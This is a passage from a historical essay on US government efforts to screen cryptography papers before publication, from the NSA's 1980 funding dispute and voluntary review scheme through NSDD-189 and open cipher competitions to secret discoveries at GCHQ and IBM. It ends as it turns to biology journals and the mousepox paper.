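He then chose a proposal by Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA, a public-key cipher based on multiplying large primes. In *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, Adleman (2024) recalls that his 1980 application to the NSF was mostly pure mathematics, with a few paragraphs on cryptography because the subject had become fashionable. The foundation phoned to say that it would fund the proposal and that the NSA had decided to fund the cryptographic part. Adleman hung up and called Gina Kolata, a reporter at *Science*. A few hours later, Inman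 phoned him to say that there might have been a misunderstanding.

Kolata's article of 29 August 1980, which the House committee quoted at length, differs in some details. By her account, the NSF official told Adleman on 14 August that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman pressed him, the official would say only that it was an "interagency matter". Inman phoned the next day. Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983) that the foundation had cited "national security reasons". Kolata's version is probably the most reliable, since she wrote it within about two weeks of the call and had spoken to both Adleman and Inman. In all three accounts, Adleman applied to the NSF for funding and then found himself dealing with the NSA.

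Inman told Kolata that he was ready to start funding research, and that the proposals from Adleman and from Ronald Rivest, another inventor of RSA, looked like good first choices. Wallerstein gives a further, compatible reason. Inman had written to the foundation that summer that the NSA had reviewed both proposals and thought open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. The offer was fairly ordinary, because the foundation usually stood aside when an agency with a practical mission wanted to fund research. But the NSA might attach conditions on publication that the foundation would not. Adleman worried at the time that the agency might try to classify his work and cut off his funding if he refused, with no due process.

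*The New York Times* put the story on its front page. On 9 October 1980 officials from both agencies met Frank Press, the President's science adviser, and agreed that both would fund cryptography. According to a passage by Landau that Adleman reprints, researchers who took the NSA's money would have to submit their papers to it before publication, though the agency did not expect to classify the work. Adleman could choose either funder and chose the foundation, partly because he did not want anyone to take his decision as support for an NSA role in science.

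He was still subject to review, because his NSF award of December 1980 was the one with the sixty-day review clause. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's case. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent the NSA all its cryptography results when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

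The NSA made the first award from its own programme in fiscal 1982 and had funded four grants by 1983. An NSF advisory panel had warned in July 1981 that the foundation's limited budget might soon let the NSA dominate the field.

### Inman's case for control

Grant conditions did not cover researchers funded from other sources, and Inman wanted wider protection. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. He said he hoped for a discussion of what lay between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom". He also indicated that the NSA would like the kind of authority that the Atomic Energy Act gave over nuclear data, and hinted that the administration might soon propose a law.

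In a speech in January 1979, he said that some people feared the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). He knew of no law that limited the publication of private cryptography within the United States.

Inman feared that publication would expose the principles behind American ciphers, and he was more concerned because cipher equipment stays in use for decades. Wallerstein reports that some machines in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on others meant to last until 2030. The agency kept old machines going with small modifications, and a paper that revealed how newer equipment worked could shorten their useful lives considerably.

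Inman told a House subcommittee in March 1980 that none of the ideas published so far was new to the government, which had usually examined them years earlier. He was more worried about what the same bright people might do in the next ten years. He also said that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had led to the loss of vital information, but that he could not describe them in an open hearing. His audience therefore could not judge how often such losses happened or how serious they were.

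The law he had in mind was narrower than the Atomic Energy Act. It would cover only a core of information whose release was likely to do discernible harm. The government would have to prove its case and get approval from a court, perhaps a special one that could handle secrets. It would also have to promptly compensate anyone who lost money as a result. These conditions addressed many of the objections that the Justice Department had raised to the export rules in 1978.

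By the March 1980 hearing, Inman was talking about regulation but "not necessarily" legislation. He conceded that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and said he did not think any system would work without the agreement of the people it regulated. This gave him a practical reason to start with a dialogue. Landau writes that the NSA preferred a voluntary agreement but let the academics know it was still considering a law.

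### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, took up Inman's request for talks and held a meeting in May 1979. Participants recommended a study group, which the NSF agreed to fund. The Public Cryptography Study Group first met in Washington on 31 March 1980.

The group had nine members. Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel, represented the agency. George Davida, whose invention the NSA had briefly made secret, represented the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The IEEE itself, the Association for Computing Machinery, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics each had a representative, and Jonathan Knight represented the American Association of University Professors. The other two members were Ira Michael Heyman, a law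 professor about to become chancellor at Berkeley, and Werner Baum, the chairman. Baum had been chancellor of Davida's university at the time of the secrecy order.

Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended the second meeting as an observer, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some were or had been NSA consultants. He compared using such a group to asking biologists to assess physics research.

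The members did not seek or obtain security clearances, so they also lacked the evidence they needed most. Schwartz suggested that they take it on faith that published cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. On 29 May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, without yet deciding whether they wanted one.

The NSA proposed an outline for a law with two variants, one relying on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Pierce notes that either variant would have made it a crime to publish a cryptography article without a licence from the agency. The group rejected this proposal and the use of the arms export rules to control papers.

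In September a subcommittee under Heyman drafted a compromise that it called "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Authors would choose whether to submit their papers, but if they and the NSA could not agree, the government might still seek a restraint. The full group discussed the draft in October and asked Heyman to revise it to make the process voluntary, and the final version had no compulsory step.

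The members rejected compulsion mainly because they had not been able to assess how much secrecy the country needed, and because they thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. On 5 January 1981 they approved a two-year trial. Only Davida dissented.

### How the review worked

The recommended procedure had six steps.

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which areas of research it wants to see. Heyman's draft had called for as narrow a definition as possible, but the decision belonged to the agency.
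2. The NSA invites authors in those areas to submit manuscripts. An author who agrees sends the paper to the agency at the same time as to a journal, so the security review and the peer review run side by side.
3. The NSA returns the manuscript promptly. Heyman's draft had mentioned strict time limits, but neither Wallerstein nor Landau gives a number of days.
4. The agency may suggest changes, deletions or a delay, and must explain its reasons as far as it can. It may even ask the author not to publish at all, as Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, points out.
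5. A committee of five people with security clearances considers disagreements. The NSA's director appoints two of them and the President's science adviser appoints three. The committee can only advise.
6. An author who still disagrees may publish anyway, and so may the journal. Neither has any duty to submit a paper or to follow the agency's advice.

Wallerstein and Landau disagree about how a paper reaches the committee. In Wallerstein's account, an author who objects to the NSA's advice can ask for a review. In Landau's account, the NSA must consult the committee before it asks for deletions or tries to prevent publication. Her version would protect authors better, because outsiders would examine every such request even if the author did not know how to challenge it.

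The scheme put less pressure on authors than the uranium committee of 1940, which had worked through journal editors. The professional societies let authors decide whether to submit their papers to the NSA. The American Mathematical Society publicised the agency's request for participants without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit their papers but did not ask whether they had.

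### Davida's dissent

Davida wrote a minority report opposing restraints of any kind. To the extent that the majority answered his objections, it did so mostly through the design of the scheme.

He argued first that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real cipher systems. He had told Congress that cheap microprocessors let people turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. For example, a faster way to factor large numbers would be both a result in pure mathematics and an attack on RSA. The majority relied on the NSA to define its own interests after consulting the societies, which was a weak answer because the agency could not say publicly what it most wanted to protect.

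Davida also questioned whether the NSA could lawfully control publication, and cited the Justice Department's finding that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. This objection largely did not apply to the majority's scheme, which penalised nobody, but it applied better to the compulsory powers the NSA still hoped for.

Davida feared that the voluntary scheme would become a first step towards those powers, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that the country needed them. The group's majority had rejected compulsion, limited the trial to two years and accepted the need for secrecy only as a working hypothesis. Davida still had some reason to worry. Pierce reports that the NSA later threatened to enforce restrictive laws because too few researchers were cooperating. But Congress never passed the new law the agency wanted.

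Davida's broadest argument was that weak encryption in business and private life endangered the country more than published research did. Landau mentions that the Soviet Union used information from intercepted telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture to help it buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973. Neither the majority nor Davida had seen the secret evidence, so the majority could not weigh such losses against the harm publication might do to the NSA's work, and Davida could not show that the losses were greater.

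Finally, he expected that withholding results would harm the quality and direction of research. In his view, the agency should protect its lead by doing better research than others, not by limiting what they published. Under the majority's scheme, authors could avoid much of the delay from review by submitting a paper to the agency and a journal at the same time, but readers would still never see deleted passages.

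Davida had allies inside the government. In July 1981, a panel of NSF advisers called the proposed review "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American research. It considered cryptography no more dangerous than many other areas of basic research, and unusual only because a single agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years. A month earlier, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, had recommended minimal restraints on private exports and patents, government support for open research, and a formal way to settle conflicts between private and military interests.

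### What the review produced

Wallerstein reported in 1982 that about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA thought that two had implications for national security, and in both cases the problem was resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Landau's 1983 article gives a total of 35, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Landau may have used an older figure, or the two writers may have counted different things. Neither Wallerstein nor Landau mentions an author withdrawing a paper.

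For the next figure, from 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports an NSA spokeswoman's statement that the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received. She did not give the total number of papers. If the agency objected to the other 7%, that rate would be only slightly higher than the roughly 4% to 6% implied by the early counts.

Nobody seems to have counted the authors who declined to take part. Pierce cites a cryptographer who turned down an NSF grant because he feared that the NSA would control his funding and research. Markoff found that many universities and corporate laboratories cooperated, but some mathematicians refused because they thought the arrangement threatened the free exchange of ideas. Davida, who had not changed his mind, told Markoff that the agency had "bullied the academic community".

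Pierce concluded in 1984 that the scheme had failed, writing that the researchers it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. But he took those words from James Bamford's *The Puzzle Palace*, published in 1982, and the NSA had set out its procedures for the mathematicians only in April of that year. The judgement therefore covers at most the first months of the scheme.

The number of submissions also counts against the claim that nearly everyone ignored the scheme. Wallerstein estimated that the field consisted of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Even if the 46 submitted papers had arrived over two full years, they would have made up roughly a quarter of the field's output. MIT's habit of sending everything to the agency may explain a good part of this, but the share is still too large to fit that claim.

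Pierce made a stronger argument when he said that a voluntary system could never give the NSA what it wanted, a review of every important paper. Agency officials had the same complaint, and told the National Academy's panel they feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published without their review. They thought the danger would grow as more people entered the field. They also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, presumably because a journal's referees might read a sensitive result before the agency could object. Pierce concluded that Congress should pass a law requiring limited review.

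Wallerstein's more favourable account fairly describes how the scheme handled routine papers. He credited cryptography with some unusual advantages, such as the small number of researchers, most of whom worked together, and an agency that understood the subject because it used it. But the low rate of objections is little evidence of how well the scheme protected secrets, because most cryptography papers may have been harmless, or researchers who expected trouble may not have submitted theirs.

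### The Merkle paper

In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, who did not control whether it would be published. Merkle had been one of the students who stood silently on stage at Cornell in 1977, and was by then a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto. He had designed ciphers that ran fast on ordinary computers.

The usual cipher at the time was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard that IBM had designed in the 1970s for special chips that most computers lacked. Merkle estimated that DES ran five to ten times slower in software than an equally secure cipher designed for software would. He reported that his method could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on a Sun workstation.

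DES and Khufu, the faster of Merkle's two ciphers for large amounts of data, both split a 64-bit block into halves and repeatedly use one half to alter the other. The alterations come from S-boxes, tables that replace one pattern of bits with another. DES uses eight small tables at once, which suits a chip that can do several lookups in parallel. Khufu uses one much larger table at a time, and each result affects the next lookup, so a small change in the message quickly spreads through the whole block. Khufu also computes its tables from the user's key, which can be up to 512 bits long, compared with 56 for DES.

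The design criteria for the S-boxes, the substitution tables in DES, were secret, and Markoff reports that the NSA restricted publication about S-box technology. Merkle wanted designers to publish their criteria so that users could be confident that nobody had hidden a weakness in the tables.

Xerox did not publish the paper. Its executives told Markoff that the company had shown it to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program. They said the NSA had told Xerox it would prefer the paper not be published. The agency's spokeswoman said it had no record of reviewing the paper.

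The reason is also in dispute. John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, wrote that Merkle had phoned him with the news. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) says he understood that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. Xerox's vice president for research said the decision was a business one and denied that the NSA had applied any pressure. Gilmore's account is secondhand, but a company that sells to the NSA would have a reason to comply even without a threat.

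The study group's procedure left the final decision to authors and publishers, but did not account for an employer with its own reasons to please the NSA. Xerox also could not recall the copies of the paper that Merkle had already given to several colleagues for comment. One of them, worried that the agency was restricting the paper, passed a copy to Gilmore.

On 13 July 1989 Gilmore posted the full text on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, which carried it to more than 8,000 sites. He also offered printed copies for $10 each. He reasoned that the work was not classified or government-funded, and that the export rules exempted anything already on sale to the public.

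Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue him. He had written that Merkle had not requested or suggested the release, and Merkle sent the sites a short letter saying he disagreed with it.

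## How the dispute changed openness in cryptography

While the NSA was trying voluntary review with cryptographers, the Reagan administration was worried about openness across American science. The Soviet Union was acquiring American technology for its armed forces, and some officials wanted tighter limits on what scientists could publish or tell foreigners. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel reported in 1982, and in 1985 President Reagan cited its findings when he set a rule for all federally funded fundamental research.

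### What leaked through open research

The Corson panel saw secret evidence, which the Public Cryptography Study Group never did. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency briefed all the panel's members and gave six of them fuller briefings. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of Western technology. The Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of Western machines for making microchips. Intelligence officials thought that Soviet and East European intelligence services had collected about 70% of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union obtained. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations.

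Very little of the lost technology came from universities. Bobby Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a Senate subcommittee in May 1982 that direct exchanges by scientists and students accounted for "only a small percentage" of the losses (*Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, 1982). The panel knew of well-documented losses of technology, but none through open scientific communication, and no intelligence agency could give it specific evidence that information from a university had damaged national security. The incidents on file mostly involved visitors from the Soviet bloc who abused the terms of their stay, for instance by spending long hours in the library on subjects outside their field. One or two had taken part in plainly illegal intelligence work.

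The National Academies panel admitted that this evidence was thin. The government had set up a committee to study the leaks only in late 1981. To prove a single loss, an analyst would have to trace a piece of information from an American laboratory to the Soviet Union and then to a particular weapon. The agencies were most concerned about know-how, the practical skill that a visitor picks up by working in a laboratory for months. Scientific papers rarely contain it, so screening manuscripts would have done little to prevent its transfer.

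The panel's evidence also applies less to cryptography than to other fields. It concerned technology that the Soviet Union had taken and might use, whereas the NSA feared that a foreign government would read a paper and replace a weak cipher. The agency would then be unable to read that government's messages, but there would be no stolen equipment as evidence of the loss.

### The grey area

The panel thought that most university research should be completely open and that the government should classify a small part of it. Between the two it left a narrow grey area. Research fell into this area only if it did not warrant classification and involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

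- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or other friendly countries that could supply it control it equally well.

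For such work the panel would accept two restrictions, both by written agreement. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working directly on the project, though not from the university's classrooms or buildings. It could also ask authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a publisher. It would then have sixty days to request changes but could not order them. The panel wanted the government to count these restrictions regularly, because agencies had kept too few records for anyone to judge how often controls were worthwhile.

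The National Academies panel discussed cryptography separately because some officials saw the NSA's voluntary review as a model for other sciences. The panel doubted that it would work elsewhere, partly because, as Wallerstein said, cryptography was a small field and the NSA knew the subject. It added that cryptographers could easily see the military implications of their results. The panel had seen that in agencies without such expertise, the safe course for an official in doubt was to refuse.

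Public-key cryptography easily met the first two of the four conditions, because it had gone from an idea to a usable cipher within about a year and armies need ciphers. Most people outside the agencies could not judge whether it met the third, because they did not know how good Soviet ciphers already were. Public-key cryptography failed the fourth condition once cryptographers in Israel and Europe were publishing freely.

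### Classification or nothing

In September 1985 Reagan signed NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It repeated the Corson panel's conclusion that open research had contributed little to Soviet gains, but left out the panel's grey area. The directive made classification the only way to restrict the "conduct or reporting" of federally funded fundamental research, except as statutes provided. This ruled out the sixty-day review that the panel would have allowed in a few cases. The NSA's review of cryptography papers could continue because authors were free to ignore its advice, so the review did not count as a restriction.

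The rule has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded work, and its exception for statutes allows restrictions under export law. It also promises openness only "to the maximum extent possible", and any later president can revoke it. Universities still welcomed it, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, warned of a loophole in the directive and the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers.

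In November 2001, after the September attacks, the White House confirmed that the directive would remain in effect while the administration reviewed its export controls. Rice (2001) gave this assurance in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, addressed to Harold Brown of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute. Defence agencies nevertheless placed more restrictions on what researchers could disclose about unclassified work. In June 2008 a senior Pentagon official told them to stop, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. His successor sent out a nearly identical memorandum in May 2010, which the Federation of American Scientists (2010) found puzzling because nobody had explained why it was needed. The most likely reason is that some contracting officers were still adding restrictions.

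Since then the pressure has shifted from what scientists publish to whom they work with. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on China counted about 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. Just over half involved institutions tied to China's defence research and industry. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, barred fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies. By April it had also prohibited researchers with fundamental research awards from collaborating with anyone on a US government restricted list. The House committee welcomed this change in *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). The Department of War then gave certain universities until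 31 August to audit their foreign collaborations and report back.

Other agencies are moving in the same direction. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, praised an open research environment but also set out plans for automated vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. In December, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that the National Science Foundation had dropped some of its most controversial proposals for grants, but that research groups were still pressing it to change its security policies.

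None of these measures requires scientists to submit papers for security review. But NSDD-189 protects the conduct of research as well as its reporting, and a ban on certain collaborators restricts conduct. Some of the new checks are based on statutes such as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, so they fall within the directive's exception. In effect, they revive the part of Corson's grey area that let the government exclude people from a project, but without the four conditions he set to keep it narrow.

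### Conferences, competitions and published attacks

Cryptographers were meeting openly well before NSDD-189. In August 1981, seven months after the study group approved voluntary review, they gathered at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for the first of the annual Crypto conferences. At the second, in 1982, they founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research. A European conference series began the same year, and the association started a journal in 1988. When Wallerstein described the field in 1982, it produced fewer than 100 papers a year. In 2024, the association's online archive alone received about 2,000. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the field has also widened, but its output has clearly grown greatly.

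The government began choosing ciphers more openly. In the 1970s it had picked the Data Encryption Standard (DES) from very few submissions, and IBM would not fully explain the cipher's design. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a replacement and required them to publish their designs and reasoning. Cryptographers spent two years trying to break the fifteen first-round candidates and presenting the results at open conferences. In October 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard.

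Cryptographers trust this procedure because nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher will resist every possible attack. They can become confident in a cipher only when skilled people who would gain a reputation by breaking it try and fail. For example, SIKE, a candidate in the competition for post-quantum ciphers that NIST began in 2016, relied on a method that researchers had studied for eleven years. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had kept SIKE for a further round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. If they had been required to keep the attack secret, NIST might have gone on considering a useless cipher.

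The SIKE attack did little harm because hardly anyone relied on the cipher yet. An attack on a widely used cipher exposes real messages until people replace the cipher, which can take years. The success of the competitions is therefore much better evidence for publishing attacks on candidates than for immediately publishing attacks on systems already in use.

In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that would let officials with legal authority recover the key. It used Skipjack, a classified cipher from the NSA. Virtually all the written comments NIST received opposed the plan, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the key recovery feature and still use the cipher. Users had to rely on the NSA's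 assurance that Skipjack was secure until the agency declassified it in 1998. Academics soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, the repeated steps of scrambling, but not the full cipher, so Skipjack was apparently sound.

An open procedure can still go wrong if officials are slow to act on what publication reveals. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had designed. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, seven years after that warning, when leaked NSA documents had revived suspicions about it.

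### Public-key cryptography in secret

Two discoveries allow a rough test of what secrecy gains, because people working in secret made them first and academics later rediscovered them.

In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wrote a paper showing that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He called this "non-secret encryption" but had no practical way to do it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a practical method.

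Cocks's method was nearly the same as RSA. The recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, *n*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *n*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11, for example, *n* is 33 and the message 2 becomes 8, because 2³³ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 33. Someone who knows the two primes can easily turn the 8 back into a 2. Anyone else would have to factor *n* or break the encryption another way, which is easy when *n* is 33 but very hard when it is hundreds of digits long. The main difference in RSA is that the recipient chooses a separate power, usually much smaller than *n*.

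In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a method for agreeing on a key over an open line. It closely resembled the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

| Discovery | First found in secret | Found publicly | Gap | Secret work made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years | 1997 |
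| RSA-type cipher | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years | 1997 |
| Key agreement | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret, and the American inventors worked without knowing about it. The agency seems to have gained little from the secrecy. Its computers were too slow to make the methods attractive, and it did not put them into service in the 1970s. At best, secrecy kept the idea from foreign governments for a few more years. GCHQ stayed silent for another two decades after the Americans published, even though the method was by then public.

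Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before GCHQ acknowledged his work. MIT, not the British government, held the American patent on RSA. Secrecy also limited what other people could do with the idea. The papers that Ellis and his two colleagues wrote in the 1970s do not describe digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message and are among the main uses of public-key cryptography today. Diffie and Hellman proposed them in 1976. The academics were thinking about business between strangers, and GCHQ's mathematicians about military messages.

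Inman said in 1980 that none of the published ideas was new to the government. The British work makes this easier to believe, since GCHQ and the NSA work closely together. It also weakens his case for control, because it shows that outsiders could reach the decade's most important results within a few years without seeing anything secret.

### The attack that IBM kept quiet

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. It is a general way to attack block ciphers, which encrypt a message in fixed-size pieces over many rounds.

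The attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in chosen bits. In each round the cipher mixes in some key bits, *k*, by an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which flips a bit of the data wherever the key has a 1. It flips the same positions in both messages, so their difference stays the same:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key. The S-boxes, the cipher's substitution tables, do change the difference, but some results are more likely than others. The attacker links likely results from round to round to predict the difference just before the last round, then collects many pairs of messages and tries each possible value for part of the last round's key. The right value makes the predicted difference appear more often than it would by chance.

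The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the method at the Crypto conference in 1990. It easily defeated several ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Their best attack on full DES, from 1992, required the encryptions of 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, about 140 trillion, which no real user would supply. They also found that small changes to the S-boxes made DES much weaker, which strongly suggested that its designers had known about the attack.

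Don Coppersmith, one of those designers, confirmed in 1994 that the IBM team had known of the attack in 1974 and had built the S-boxes to withstand it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

The public had known since the 1970s that IBM was withholding information about the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) describes a workshop at which scientists complained that they could not fully assess DES without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss publicly. Some critics suspected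 that the agency had planted a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only it could use. The committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but it published only a summary of a classified study.

Historians still have conflicting accounts of who deserves credit for the S-boxes. Coppersmith gave it to IBM. The Senate committee wrote that the NSA had "indirectly assisted", and the National Research Council thought that the agency's suggested changes had strengthened the cipher against this attack. On any of these accounts, the real weakness was the key rather than the S-boxes the critics had focused on. IBM had shortened the key from 128 bits to 56 after the NSA persuaded it that a smaller one was enough. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

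Because differential cryptanalysis was kept secret, the NSA had up to sixteen years to use it against foreign ciphers whose designers did not know about it. The advantage could have been large, but the agency has not disclosed whether it read any messages this way. If it did, this case is much stronger evidence for the benefits of secrecy than the British one.

Keeping the attack secret hurt people who were designing ciphers without knowing about it. Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's method broke its standard version. The method also broke Khafre, one of the two ciphers in the Ralph Merkle paper that the NSA had not wanted Xerox to publish. Merkle presented Khafre at the same 1990 conference where Biham and Shamir presented their attack. A year later, Biham and Shamir showed that a personal computer could break the 16-round version of Khafre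 in about an hour, using about 1,500 chosen messages. An NSA reviewer who knew the technique could probably have warned Merkle in 1989, but an honest explanation would have revealed it.

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, of Mitsubishi Electric, published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that the designers of DES had apparently not prepared for. It looks for simple equations relating message, key and output that hold slightly more often than chance would predict. The S-boxes in DES gave much less protection against it than against differential cryptanalysis. In 1994 Matsui used twelve workstations to recover a DES key in fifty days.

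### Why openness won

The NSA's failure to control cryptography papers is at best half the reason openness won, though cryptographers sometimes tell it as the whole story. The agency did fail to get compulsory powers, and if Congress had passed its proposed law, which required a licence for every article, the conferences of the 1980s would have looked very different. But the voluntary scheme that followed can hardly have caused openness by failing, since it seldom tried to stop anything. It was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council judged that the agency had asked for only a few changes and that the scheme had apparently had no lasting chilling effect on academic research. The committee behind that judgement included both Hellman and Ann Caracristi, a retired NSA official, so it was not just one side's opinion.

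Commercial demand explains more of the change than the dispute over screening does. A 1981 report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, discussed transfers between banks, automated tellers and scrambled broadcasts, and criticized federal policy for considering almost nothing but national security. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. When the agency announced that it would stop endorsing them after 1988 and promote classified designs, banks and other industries objected to the cost of switching. This dispute over DES helped to produce the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave NIST responsibility for civilian standards. The National Research Council traced the spread of civilian cryptography to banks, firms with trade secrets, computer networks and mobile phones, and did not mention screening among the causes. Companies that bought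 encryption also needed people who could test it, and they could hire them only from a field that trained students openly.

Foreign research gradually made American controls less useful. Israelis published differential cryptanalysis, a Japanese engineer published linear cryptanalysis, and Belgians designed the cipher that replaced DES. But most of the leading public work before 1981 was American, so foreign competition cannot explain how the field opened. The internet also came too late to explain the opening, although it made a released paper or program almost impossible to recall, as Xerox found in 1989. The court cases came later still and concerned software. They helped to free source code from export licences, but by then cryptographers had been publishing papers freely for about fifteen years.

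The order of events suggests that the change began mainly because Congress never passed a licensing law and businesses wanted ciphers they could check. Foreign research, the internet and the courts then made it hard to reverse. Nobody can test this explanation properly, because there was no comparable field under compulsory review.

Researchers can count conferences, papers, standards and the NSA's requests for changes, but not the papers that authors decided not to write, the students who chose another subject, or the foreign messages that the NSA lost because of a publication. Inman still refused to give details of such losses in a 1982 article that the National Research Council quotes, so outsiders could not check their size.

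The known examples of secrecy are also a biased sample. GCHQ and IBM disclosed their discoveries only after academics had found the same results. If a government mathematician made a discovery in the 1970s that nobody outside has matched, the agency has good reason to keep it secret, and it is missing from any comparison of secret and public discovery dates. The known cases therefore probably understate how long secrecy lasts.

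## Biology journals as screeners

Biology had no equivalent of the NSA, which understood cryptography and wanted to read papers on it before publication. When American officials began to worry about biology papers in 2001, journal editors did most of the screening, though they had little experience with secrecy.

The biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference made rules for experiments, not papers, though people often trace this screening to them. They feared that a gene-spliced microbe might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines for gene-splicing experiments based on the Asilomar recommendations. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, added stricter rules in February 1977, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts. A scientist who followed all these rules could still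 publish the results in full.

Ronald Atlas, the president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), told Congress in October 2002 that stopping people from misusing research was a different problem from stopping microbes from escaping (Atlas, 2002, *Conducting Research During the War on Terrorism*). Three months later, he still called Asilomar the closest experience biologists had, and asked what the equivalent of a high-containment laboratory would be for information (Atlas, 2003, *Preserving Scientific Integrity and Safeguarding Our Citizens*). Nobody had a good answer, because a journal cannot limit a published method to readers with good intentions the way a laboratory can contain a microbe while scientists study it.

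### Why papers became the issue

In early 2001 an Australian team reported in the *Journal of Virology*, one of the ASM's journals, that it had altered the mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents. The altered virus unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but readers worried that somebody might alter the related smallpox virus in the same way.

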